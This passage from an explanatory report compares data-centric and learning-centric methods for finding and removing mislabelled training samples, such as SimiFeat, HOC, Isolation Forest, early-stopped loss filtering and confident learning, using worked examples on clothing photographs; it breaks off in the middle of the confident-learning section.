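# Data-centric and learning-centric removal of noisy training samples, and why the two remove different samples

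## What counts as a noisy sample, and what are the two ways of finding one?

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories. It learns from a training set, in which each sample is a picture with a label naming its category. Checking a million labels by hand is slow and expensive, so large training sets almost always contain mistakes, and engineers often delete suspicious samples before training the final model. They can choose what to delete in two broad ways. Data-centric curation checks each sample against fixed rules or similar samples. Learning-centric curation trains a model on the uncleaned data and deletes the samples that the model handles badly. *Automatic Dataset Construction (ADC)* (Liu, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested one method of each kind on about a million clothing photographs. Each method deleted roughly a quarter of the set, but only 6.21% of the photographs were deleted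 by both.

Those photographs came from image search engines. Liu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "white cotton fisherman sweater" and labelled every picture returned with the search phrase. A picture returned for "white cotton sweater" may show a cardigan, a grey sweater, or a cream sweater that some viewers would call white. It may show a chart of washing instructions and no clothing, or be too dark for anyone to name the garment. It may also duplicate a picture returned for "white wool sweater".

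Label noise means labels that do not match what the sample shows. Under that definition, the cardigan is noise. The grey sweater is noise if the label includes colour, but not if the model only has to tell sweaters from dresses. The clothing dataset has both levels, with 12 garment types split into 12,000 subclasses by colour, material and pattern. There is no settled answer for the cream sweater.

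Duplicates are a separate problem, since both copies can carry a correct label. They are also very common in web data. Before cleaning, 64.16% of the clothing images turned up under more than one query. For *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) had medical crowd workers review 16,577 photographs of skin diseases and count each kind of fault separately. They found near-duplicates among 21% of the images, label errors among 32%, and off-topic pictures, such as X-rays or presentation slides, among 4%. The workers agreed with each other more on duplicates than on label errors, which suggests that label errors are less clear-cut.

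The washing chart has a wrong label, but no label in the set would be right for it. This matters because some cleaning methods replace a bad label rather than delete the sample. Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, sorted three random samples of 2,000 images from a web-search dataset by hand. On average, 70.3% had the correct label, 5.3% belonged to another class in the set, and 24.4% belonged to no class in the set. Replacing the label with another from the set therefore could not fix more than four in five of the wrongly labelled images.

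The dark picture is a bad input, but its label may well be true. Bad inputs can also lead to wrong labels. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded clean images step by step and recorded how a pool of classifiers labeled them. As the contrast dropped, a dog's fur and snout disappeared from view and it came to look like a black cat. Speckle filled the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looked like an 8.

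Hard examples are correctly labelled samples that are rare or ambiguous, so models get them wrong or learn them late. An example is a white cotton sweater photographed from behind, folded on a shelf. Hard examples cause most of the trouble in this subject because they resemble mislabelled ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) examines entropy, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible classes, on images of skin lesions. During training, entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled images and stayed high for mislabelled ones, but it could not reliably separate the mislabelled images from difficult ones with correct labels.

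### How much noise, and of what kind

The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), cites rates between 8.0% and 38.5% in real datasets. The rate depends a good deal on whose answers are used as labels. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid three workers to label each of 50,000 small photographs from ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Taking the majority vote gave a noise rate of 9.03%, and using one worker's answers gave about 18%. Choosing a wrong answer whenever any of the three workers gave one raised the rate to 40.21%.

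A single rate hides which classes people confuse with which. The noise transition matrix records that. Its entry $T_{ij} = P(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i)$ is the probability that a sample whose true class is $i$ ends up with the label $j$. Suppose a set of 1,000 photographs contains 800 sweaters and 200 cardigans, with these entries (the counts are in brackets):

| True garment | Label "sweater" | Label "cardigan" |
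| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweater (800) | 0.85 (680) | 0.15 (120) |
| Cardigan (200) | 0.40 (80) | 0.60 (120) |

There are 120 + 80 = 200 wrong labels, a noise rate of 20%. About one in ten of the photographs labeled "sweater" are mislabeled (80 of 760), compared with half of those labeled "cardigan" (120 of 240). The rates differ because there are many more sweaters than cardigans, so even a small fraction of the sweaters, when mislabeled, can make up a large share of the photographs labeled "cardigan".

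The labels in this example still carry information. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states the condition for two classes: the two flip rates must sum to less than 1, and here they sum to 0.55. If 60% of sweaters and 60% of cardigans alike received the label "cardigan", the flip rates would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the label would say nothing about the garment. (Readers who look up these matrices should check which way round they run. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) puts the observed labels on the rows and the true ones on the columns, the reverse of the table above.)

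Researchers distinguish three kinds of noise by what the flip probability depends on.

- In random noise, also called symmetric or uniform noise, it depends on nothing. Every label has the same chance of flipping, and every wrong class is an equally likely destination. With 12 garment types and a noise rate of 20%, each of the 11 wrong types receives about 1.8% of a class's samples.
- In class-dependent noise it depends on the true class. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which people take for a cat more often than for a fish. In the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected, trucks and automobiles swapped about 25–30% of the time, far more than other pairs. One transition matrix describes this kind of noise completely.
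- In instance-dependent noise it depends on the individual sample as well. A blurry X-ray attracts more wrong diagnoses than a sharp one of the same disease. Each picture $x$ now has its own matrix $T(x)$.

Under the third kind, the 15% flip rate could be an average over 640 clear photographs, 5% of them mislabeled, and 160 photographs of folded sweaters, 55% of them mislabeled. That makes 32 + 88 = 120 errors, as before, and the matrix in the table does not change. But most of the photographs of folded sweaters now have the wrong label.

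Human labeling errors seem to be mostly instance-dependent. Wei and colleagues found this pattern when they compared their workers' mistakes with class-dependent noise, by inspection and by statistical tests. Much of the research on noisy labels nevertheless uses random or class-dependent noise, which researchers can produce by flipping labels in a clean dataset. Such experiments may overstate how well the methods work. Islam and colleagues found that two well-known training methods for noisy data, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on labels that came from degraded images, although they had handled a comparable amount of noise from fallible annotators.

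### What wrong labels do to a network

A large neural network can learn a wrong label as thoroughly as a right one. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard image networks trained on completely random labels reached zero training error and took only a small constant factor longer to train. They did no better than chance on new images, because the labels had no relation to the images. Networks fit wrong labels mostly in the later stage of training, known as memorisation, and learning-centric curation uses that delay to find noisy samples.

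Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, deliberately flipped labels in two sets of aerial and satellite images on which their network otherwise scored at least 90%. With 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy dropped by 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the kind of noise. With 70% wrong, it dropped by 45.7 to 69.9 points.

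Noise-robust training is an alternative to deleting samples. It keeps the data as they are and changes how the model learns from them. Song and colleagues reviewed 62 such methods. One example uses a known or estimated transition matrix. The training procedure multiplies the network's prediction by the matrix before comparing it with the label. If the network predicts "sweater" with certainty, the result gives the label "cardigan" a 15% probability, so a stray "cardigan" label pulls the network less strongly towards the wrong answer. This method removes no samples and doesn't require anyone to decide which particular labels are wrong.

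Removal does require that decision for every sample, but it produces a cleaned dataset that other people can inspect and use for other models. Its typical fault is deleting too many correctly labelled samples along with the bad ones, which Song and colleagues call over-cleaning. Some methods are in between. They skip suspicious samples during training, using much the same criteria as a filter, but don't produce a cleaned dataset.

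### Scoring a detector

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) separates detecting noisy samples from deciding what to do with them. A detector is any procedure that marks samples as probably noisy, usually by giving each one a score and marking those above a threshold. A curator can then delete the marked samples, correct their labels, or keep the images and discard only the labels. If the curator deletes them, the marked samples form the removal set.

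Take the 1,000 photographs again, 200 of them noisy and 800 good, and suppose a detector marks 250, of which 150 really are noisy. Three figures describe the result:

- Precision is the share of marked samples that are really noisy: 150 of 250, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of noisy samples that the detector marked: 150 of 200, or 75%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of good samples that it marked: 100 of 800, or 12.5%.

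After deletion, 750 photographs remain, 50 of them noisy, so the noise rate has fallen from 20% to 6.7%. Deletion also removed 100 good photographs. A detector that marked 250 photographs at random would catch about 50 noisy ones, a precision of 20%. The precision of random marking equals the noise rate on average, so a precision of 60% is good on this set but would be no better than chance on a set where 60% of the labels were wrong.

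Precision also falls sharply when noise is rare, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. If only 40 of the 1,000 photographs were noisy, the detector would mark 30 noisy ones and 120 good ones, so four out of five deletions would be mistakes.

Many papers combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 for the first detector above. The score depends on which class it describes. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) considers a detector that marks nothing in a set with 20% noise. Its F1 score is 0 for finding noisy samples but about 0.89 for finding clean ones. A curator who has only the noisy data can't compute precision, recall or F1. Researchers compute them on sets where they flipped the labels themselves or paid people to check them.

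### Two families of detector

A data-centric detector might find the ten photographs most similar to a given one and mark that one as noisy if most of the ten have a different label. A learning-centric detector might train a classifier on all the photographs with their existing labels, then mark those whose label the classifier assigns a low probability.

A method is learning-centric if it trains a model on the suspect labels and data-centric if it doesn't. Zhu and colleagues, who draw this distinction, discuss an earlier filter that, like their own method, lets similar samples vote. They class it as learning-centric because it measures similarity in the output layer of a network trained on the noisy labels. A data-centric method can still use a neural network. Theirs can measure similarity with a network trained on other data, and it uses the suspect labels only in the vote.

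Papers use these terms differently. Liu and colleagues adopt the same pair (Zhu and Yang Liu worked on both papers) and classify confident learning, which compares a trained classifier's probabilities with the given labels, as learning-centric. But they classify a 1999 filter by Carla Brodley and Mark Friedl, in which an ensemble of classifiers votes on each label, as data-centric. Those classifiers have to learn from the same noisy set, so by the test above the filter is learning-centric. Kröber and colleagues use "data-centric" more broadly, for every filter that yields a cleaned dataset, including confident learning. They describe training a network on the noisy data as the usual first step of a data-centric method. Their opposite term is "model-centric", meaning noise-robust training. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction.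 *A Survey of Dataset Refinement for Problems in Computer Vision Datasets* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses "data-centric" more broadly still, for work that includes rebalancing rare classes and choosing which unlabelled pictures to pay someone to label.

Kröber and colleagues classify a method by whether the engineer changes the data or the training, while Zhu and colleagues classify it by what the detector learned from. Both definitions are reasonable, but under the first, the two methods that disagreed about the clothing photographs are both data-centric, and the difference between them has no name. From here on, this report therefore uses Zhu and colleagues' terms. Data-centric curation removes samples by rules, or by comparing their labels and features with those of other samples, without training a model on the suspect labels. Learning-centric curation trains a model on the suspect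 data and removes samples according to its loss, confidence or predictions. Confident learning and the Brodley–Friedl ensemble are both learning-centric, as are all three filters that Kröber and colleagues tested, although the title of their paper suggests otherwise.

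## How does data-centric curation choose what to remove?

The simplest data-centric filters apply a fixed rule to every sample and ignore its label. Duplicate removal is the most common. Liu and colleagues used perceptual hashing on the clothing photographs, which turns each picture into a string of bits that hardly changes when someone resizes or recompresses the file. They treated two pictures as near-duplicates if their strings differed in fewer than three bits. Duplicates were rare within the results of a single search (0.38%) but common across searches. Removing them cut the share of pictures that appeared under more than one query from 64.16% to 52.33%. Because the filter ignores labels, if the same picture came back for "white wool sweater" and "white cotton sweater", it may keep the copy with the wrong label.

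Web text needs a looser test, because copies of a page often differ in a date or a header. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they cleaned 96 snapshots of the public web for training language models. They broke each page into overlapping runs of five words and applied 112 hash functions, each of which reduces the page to one number. Two pages get the same number from a given function with probability $s$, the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both pages together. The functions form 14 groups of eight, and two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The chance of that is

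$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

This comes to about 5% when $s$ is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75, and more than 99.9% when it is 0.9.

Other rules for text filter pages by language and form. Penedo and colleagues dropped adult sites on a blocklist, pages that a language classifier scored below 0.65 for English, and pages that failed tests of word count and repeated characters. Many curators also cap the ratio of symbols to words, since menus and code contain many symbols. Penedo and colleagues tried a cruder version from an older dataset, which drops any page containing a curly bracket, and it removed 2.8% of the text. A rule on word lengths removed 4.3%, and dropping every line that did not end in a punctuation mark removed about 30%.

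A rule can delete better text than it keeps. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest, the oldest lost up to 90% of their text. In a snapshot from 2013, the remaining 10% was worse than the deleted 90%, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Presumably good pages stay online and appear again in later snapshots, while junk disappears. They therefore switched to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately.

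None of these rules checks whether a label is correct. A sharp, unique photograph of a cardigan labelled "sweater" passes all of them, and finding it requires comparing it with other photographs.

### The nearest-neighbour vote

Wilson's editing rule, from 1972, deletes a sample if most of its $k$ nearest neighbours have a different label. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) applies the same principle to 870,514 phone apps, with $k$ set to 5 or 50. Each app is a row of features such as permissions and ratings, so a program can find its neighbours by comparing rows directly.

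Near-duplicate photographs are harder to detect, because two pictures of the same sweater on different backgrounds have few matching pixels. Image detectors therefore compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network (the encoder) uses to represent each picture. They usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

Suppose a photograph is labelled "sweater", but seven of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "jacket", two "sweater" and one "shirt". The detector marks the photograph as noisy because "jacket" gets the most votes. The photograph may show a jacket, but it may also show a thick sweater with a zip, which would make it a hard example with a correct label. The vote is the same in both cases.

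The vote makes sense only if neighbours usually share a true label. Zhu and colleagues call this clusterability and define it with a number $\delta_k$: a sample and its $k$ nearest neighbours all belong to the same true class with probability at least $1-\delta_k$. For two classes, and labels that go wrong independently with probability at most $e$, they derive a lower limit on the chance that the vote is right. It counts the sample's own label as one of the votes:

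$$P(\text{vote correct}) \ge (1-\delta_k)\;P\!\left(W<\tfrac{k+1}{2}\right)$$

Here $W$ is the number of wrong labels among the $k+1$ when each is wrong with probability $e$, so the second factor is the probability that wrong labels are in the minority. With ten neighbours, it is 0.99 if a fifth of the labels are wrong and 0.75 if two-fifths are. Using more neighbours increases this factor, but the added neighbours lie further away and are less likely to share the sample's class, so $1-\delta_k$ shrinks. Zhu and colleagues chose $k=10$.

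Their measurements suggest that full clusterability, where an image and all its nearest neighbours share one true class, often fails. Using CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on images with captions, they found that it held for 64% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes that Wei and colleagues relabelled. It held for 20% in CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. Detection still worked fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.79 for finding real human errors, because a vote needs only most of the neighbours to be right.

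### SimiFeat and Docta

SimiFeat is the name that Zhu and colleagues gave to two detectors based on this assumption. One of them is the vote. The other ranks the samples and marks a fixed number of them, and this is the one that Liu and colleagues used, through an open-source tool called Docta, when they removed 26.36% of the clothing photographs. Zhu and colleagues made SimiFeat a module of Docta in May 2023. The procedure has five steps:

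1. Embed every sample with a pretrained encoder.
2. Estimate the noise transition matrix from how often neighbouring samples have the same label.
3. Score each sample by how well its label agrees with the labels of its ten nearest neighbours.
4. Within each label, mark the lowest-scoring samples, as many as the matrix implies are wrong.
5. Delete the marked samples or relabel them.

Some methods estimate the transition matrix without any correct labels. Earlier ones trained a model on the noisy data and used it to look for anchor points, samples that almost certainly belong to one class. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) uses neighbours instead. Its estimator, HOC ("high-order consensus"), assumes that a sample and its two nearest neighbours share a true class, and that errors in their three labels are independent.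 Under these assumptions, how often the three labels agree depends only on the transition matrix and the true size of each class.

The 1,000 photographs of sweaters and cardigans from the earlier example show how this works. Let $p$ be the true share of sweaters, $a$ the chance that a sweater gets the label "sweater", and $b$ the chance that a cardigan gets it. A program can count how often one photograph has that label, how often a photograph and its nearest neighbour both do, and how often a photograph and both neighbours do. In the example, the counts would come out near these values:

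$$\begin{aligned} pa+(1-p)b &= 0.76\\ pa^2+(1-p)b^2 &= 0.61\\ pa^3+(1-p)b^3 &= 0.5041 \end{aligned}$$

These three equations have three unknowns. They reduce to $x^2-1.25x+0.34=0$, whose two solutions, 0.85 and 0.40, are $a$ and $b$. The first equation then gives $p=0.8$. These are the true values, found without using any verified labels. The equations don't determine which solution belongs to which garment. HOC assumes that each class gets its own label more often than any other, so $a$ must be 0.85.

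With more classes, the frequency of each combination of three labels is

$$P(\tilde{y}_1=j,\ \tilde{y}_2=l,\ \tilde{y}_3=m)=\sum_i p_i\,T_{ij}\,T_{il}\,T_{im}$$

For 12 garment types there are 1,728 such combinations and 156 numbers to estimate. A program searches for the class sizes and the matrix that best reproduce the observed frequencies. Zhu, Song and Liu proved that only one solution fits if the assumptions hold, the matrix is invertible, and the frequencies are exact.

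HOC needs a weaker condition than a ten-neighbour vote does, since only two neighbours have to share the sample's class. Zhu, Song and Liu measured how often this condition holds, using encoders trained on noisy versions of the CIFAR datasets. It held for 88% of the sampled images on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, and for 65% on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise.

The basic version also uses one matrix for the whole dataset. *AQuA* (2023), a benchmark of tools for assessing labels, notes that many studies assume one matrix is enough, but that real data may violate this assumption. To avoid it, Zhu, Song and Liu also estimated separate matrices for small groups of similar images. They used the matrices to correct a classifier's training under 60% instance-dependent noise. Local matrices raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 77.4% on ten classes but lowered it from 53.0% to 49.8% on a hundred, where each group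 had too few images to estimate the larger matrix.

SimiFeat then scores the samples. For the photograph labelled "sweater", the neighbours' labels form a list $\hat{y}$ with 0.7 for jacket, 0.2 for sweater and 0.1 for shirt. The score of label $j$ is the cosine similarity between this list and a list with 1 for $j$ and 0 elsewhere:

$$\text{Score}(\hat{y},j)=\frac{\hat{y}_j}{\lVert\hat{y}\rVert}$$

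Here the score is $0.2/0.735=0.27$. The same photograph labelled "jacket" would score 0.95. Dividing by the length of the list matters when the vote is split. Suppose two photographs labelled "sweater" each have four sweaters among their ten neighbours. The first photograph's other six neighbours are all jackets, while the second's are three jackets and three shirts. The share of sweaters is 0.4 for both, but the first scores 0.55 and the second 0.69. The lower score correctly marks the photograph with a clear rival label as more suspicious.

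The cut-off comes from the matrix. By Bayes' rule, the share of correct labels among the samples labelled $j$ is

$$P(y=j\mid\tilde{y}=j)=\frac{T_{jj}\,p_j}{P(\tilde{y}=j)}$$

In the example this is $0.85\times0.8/0.76$, or 89.5%, for "sweater" and $0.6\times0.2/0.24$, or 50%, for "cardigan". SimiFeat therefore marks the 80 lowest-scoring of the 760 photographs labelled "sweater" and the 120 lowest-scoring of the 240 labelled "cardigan". Whether it marks a photograph with a score of 0.27 depends on how many others with the same label score lower. If the quota equals the number of noisy samples, the detector marks one good sample for every noisy sample it misses, so precision equals recall. In the CIFAR experiments, Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure 21 times with randomly altered copies of the images, and marked a sample if it fell below the cut-off in more than half of the runs.

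A curator can now delete the marked samples or relabel them. The version of Docta that Liu and colleagues describe can give each marked sample a new label based on its neighbours, which would change the label in the example from sweater to jacket. Docta's documentation includes a text example, in which one answer in a set of conversations gave instructions for a Molotov cocktail. A human worker had rated the answer 1 on a scale of harm from 0 to 4, and Docta suggested 4. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied such errors in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* because a language model fine-tuned on unsafe conversations marked as safe may become harmful.

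Relabelling a sample from its neighbours takes less computation than the method used by Relabeler, the system in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*. Relabeler trains one network on the suspicious samples to imitate their errors, uses that network to put realistic wrong labels on clean samples, and trains another on the results to learn how each true label gets corrupted. SimiFeat assumes that the correct label is always one of the dataset's classes, so relabelling could at best change the label on the chart of washing instructions from one wrong garment to another.

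### Isolation Forest

Anomaly detection looks for samples that are unlike the rest. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues used a well-known method, Isolation Forest, on the phone apps. It picks a random feature, splits the data at a random value of that feature, and repeats until each sample is separated from the others. A sample in a crowded region takes many splits to separate, and an unusual one takes few. Isolation Forest builds many of these random trees and marks the samples that took the fewest splits on average. It never computes a distance between two samples, so it needs little computation on large datasets.

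Isolation Forest doesn't use labels, so Dobles Montalvan and colleagues ran it separately on each class to flag apps that were unusual among those with the same label. Among photographs labelled "sweater", this method could flag a mislabelled jacket. It would also flag a correctly labelled sweater in an odd colour, and it would miss mislabelled cardigans if there were enough of them to form their own cluster.

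The curator also has to choose in advance what share of the data to mark. With this share set at 5%, the program would mark 38 of the 760 photographs labelled "sweater", whether 80 of the 760 were mislabelled or none were. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues had no verified labels to help them choose the share, so they tried five values from 1% to 20%.

### Errors that neighbours hide

Comparing neighbours fails when the same mistake happens many times. Suppose the 80 cardigans labelled "sweater" all came from one search that returned bad results. They look alike, so each one's ten nearest neighbours are others from the same search, all labelled "sweater", and it gets a perfect score of 1. The 120 correctly labelled cardigans also lie close together. The matrix estimate is then also wrong. The three frequencies become 0.76, 0.658 and 0.571, and solving the equations gives a 2% chance that a cardigan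 is labelled "sweater", when the true rate is 40%. SimiFeat would mark about two of the 760 photographs, and those probably wouldn't be cardigans.

Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, found a related weakness when they ran SimiFeat on objects cut out of VOC2012, a set of everyday photographs. They replaced some labels with the next class in a fixed list, so that "person" became "potted plant". People made up 19,322 of the 43,231 objects, so the mislabelled people far outnumbered the few real plants. HOC wrongly estimated similar error rates for the two labels, and SimiFeat marked many correctly labelled people as mislabelled. F1 stayed near 0.6 once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, whereas with labels flipped at random it reached about 0.95 at 40% noise.

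Detectors that train on the suspect labels can also miss repeated errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labels on scanned documents, found frequent systematic errors. A model trained on those labels learned the errors as if they were correct and assigned the wrong labels high confidence.

An encoder can also miss the feature that a label depends on. If it represents the shape of a garment well and its fabric badly, it will mix wool and cotton sweaters together in the embedding. A wool sweater labelled "cotton" then has about the same neighbours as a real cotton one, so its score doesn't reveal the error. Zhu and colleagues showed a strong case of this by applying an encoder trained to classify the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Only 0.22% of the resulting neighbourhoods shared one true class, and the F1 score for finding human labelling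 errors was 0.61, against 0.79 with CLIP.

Rare groups have a different problem, a shortage of neighbours. Liu and colleagues point out that an image search for "wool suit" returns mostly dark suits and very few pink or red ones. If a dataset holds only four pink suits, each has at most three others like it, so at least seven of its ten neighbours must be other items, some of which may be pink dresses. Docta has a separate function that finds rare patterns so curators can collect more of them, but its noise detector may mark the same pictures for deletion.

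Unusual samples also distort the quota, because HOC treats every disagreement between neighbours as a sign of wrong labels. Sieberichs and colleagues ran SimiFeat with five encoders on a manually corrected version of VOC2012. Depending on the encoder, it marked between 1,794 and 4,671 of 43,294 objects. The researchers inspected all the marked objects and found 63 real errors, so the method had greatly overestimated the number of errors. Most of the other marked objects were correctly labelled but partly hidden or cut off.

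### How "training-free" is it?

SimiFeat and Docta rely on a trained encoder, which determines which samples count as similar, but they don't train a model on the suspect labels. In that sense, Zhu and colleagues call SimiFeat training-free, and Docta's makers say their tool "requires no training". *Beyond Images* (2022), a follow-up to HOC, calls the pipeline training-free when clusterable features are given, and those features have to come from a network that has already been trained.

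The removal set therefore depends on the data used to train the encoder. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Clothing1M, an older set of a million clothing photographs. SimiFeat removed 23% of the images with an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 30% with CLIP. Changing only the encoder thus led to the removal of 70,000 more photographs. CLIP may also share some of a search engine's mistakes, since both use the text around pictures on the web to learn about them.

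Sieberichs and colleagues compared five encoders on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes for research on self-driving cars. They found 1,195 wrong labels using all five encoders together, but only 655 using the best single one. Most of the wrong labels were in a catch-all class called "Don't Care", where the right label is often unclear, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary classes.

On Clothing1M, Zhu and colleagues got their best result by relaxing the rule against training. They first trained the ImageNet encoder briefly on 32,000 of the noisy photographs so that it would pick up finer details of clothing. A classifier trained on the cleaned data then reached 73.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% without the extra training. This version is not purely data-centric because it learns from the suspect labels.

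## How does learning-centric curation choose what to remove?

Learning-centric curation works only if networks learn right labels sooner than wrong ones, and in ordinary training they do. Each training step adjusts the network to make the given labels more probable. Thousands of correctly labelled cardigan photos produce roughly the same adjustment, so the network soon learns what a cardigan looks like. A cardigan photo labelled "sweater" produces the opposite adjustment, but the correctly labelled photos outweigh it. The network can fit the wrong label only by learning details specific to that photo, which takes longer.

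Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in two image sets with random ones. Their networks reached their best accuracy on held-out images before fitting most of the training labels, and that accuracy fell as they fitted the wrong labels. The researchers also trained a network 100 times for one epoch (one pass through the training set), with a new random start each time. It classified some correctly labelled images correctly in nearly every run and misclassified others in nearly every run, so some good samples are hard for a network from the beginning.

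Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured the delay on 60,000 handwritten digits. They changed a fixed share of the labels to random wrong digits and trained a small network for 200 epochs, ten times at each noise rate. With 40% of the labels wrong, the network still predicted the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled images after five epochs. The table shows averages over the ten runs. A wrong label counts as fitted once the network predicts it.

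| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when half the wrong labels are fitted | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 18.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 20.1 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 20.9 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 23.2 | 20.0% |

Networks can also fit wrong labels before right ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this on arithmetic problems and handwritten digits when every update used the whole training set. Image classifiers normally update after each small batch, so this exception matters little for the filters below, but it means that the order depends on how the network is trained.

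### Small losses and early stopping

The simplest filter uses the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a sample with the given label $\tilde{y}$ it is

$$\ell=-\log p_{\tilde{y}}$$

where $p_{\tilde{y}}$ is the probability that the network gives to that label. A probability of 0.9 makes a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.05 makes a loss of 3.0. Small-loss selection keeps the samples with the lowest losses and treats the rest as noisy. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) cites six earlier works that use it.

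Some noise-robust training methods apply the same rule during training. Co-teaching trains two networks together, and as *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) describes, each selects small-loss samples for the other. DivideMix fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses and estimates the probability that each sample belongs to the low-loss group. It discards the labels of samples with a low probability but still trains on their images.

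In *Prioritized training on points that are learnable*, Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021) tested the link between loss and label errors while trying to speed up training. Earlier work recommended concentrating on high-loss samples, on the grounds that a network has nothing left to learn from the others. The team randomly replaced 10% of the labels in three image sets and found that the highest-loss samples were overwhelmingly the mislabelled ones. Training on them made the networks much worse.

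Loss is a good guide to which samples to remove only until the model starts memorising noisy labels, so the curator has to stop training early. Without correctly labelled test images, the curator can't tell when accuracy peaks. Baygorrea and Gomes describe two substitutes. One measures accuracy on held-out samples whose labels are as noisy as the training labels. The other, Label Wave, counts how many training samples change their predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops training when that count reaches its first minimum. Training to the last epoch, or until the loss levelled off, lowered test accuracy by between 12 and 66 percentage points.

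### The filter for the clothing photographs

Liu and colleagues fixed the stopping point in advance. Their filter, EarlyStopCE (CE stands for cross-entropy, the loss defined above), has five steps:

1. Load the photographs and their labels, and set up a network, a loss function and an optimiser, which is the rule for updating the network.
2. Train the network on all the photographs for one or two epochs.
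3. Run the trained network on every photograph and apply softmax, which turns its raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Record the result as the confidence.
4. Compute a threshold from the percentiles of the recorded confidences.
5. Delete every photograph whose confidence is below the threshold.

The share to delete, $x$, is a setting, and Liu and colleagues set it to 25%.

The printed pseudocode does not specify which confidence to record. Softmax produces 12 probabilities for each photograph, one per garment type, and the confidence could be the probability of the given label or the highest of the 12. If the network gives a photograph labelled "sweater" a probability of 0.05 for sweater and 0.90 for cardigan, the filter deletes it under the first reading and keeps it under the second. Using the highest probability would delete unclear photographs and keep clear ones with wrong labels.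 Liu and colleagues say that the filter targets mislabelled samples, which suggests the given label. If so, the filter is equivalent to small-loss selection, because a lower probability for the given label means a higher loss. But the step that records the confidences fetches only images, not labels, which suggests the highest probability.

The threshold line, "percentile(confidence, 100 - x)", also has a problem. With $x$ at 25, it gives the 75th percentile, so the next step would delete the 75% of photographs with confidences below that value. Liu and colleagues report deleting 25%, so the line should presumably use the 25th percentile.

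### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021, estimates how many samples to mark instead of fixing the share beforehand. It starts with out-of-fold predictions. The curator splits the training set into, for example, four parts, trains a network on three and applies it to the fourth, then repeats this until each part has been held out once. Each photograph then has probabilities from a network that was not trained on its label and so cannot have memorised it.

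The next step sets a threshold for each class $j$: the average probability of class $j$ among the samples labelled $j$.

$$t_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,\tilde{y}_i=j}p_j(x_i)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of samples labelled $j$. In the example of 1,000 photographs, 760 have the label "sweater" and 240 the label "cardigan". Suppose the first group has an average sweater probability of 0.80, and the second an average cardigan probability of 0.55, which is lower because half of those labels are wrong. A photograph then counts as a confident sweater if its sweater probability is at least 0.80, and as a confident cardigan if its cardigan probability is at least 0.55, whatever its label. (If a sample passes several thresholds, it counts for the most probable class. That cannot happen here, since the two thresholds sum to more than 1.) The counts might be:

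| Given label | Confident sweater | Confident cardigan | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sweater" (760) | 540 | 60 | 160 |
| "cardigan" (240) | 90 | 110 | 40 |

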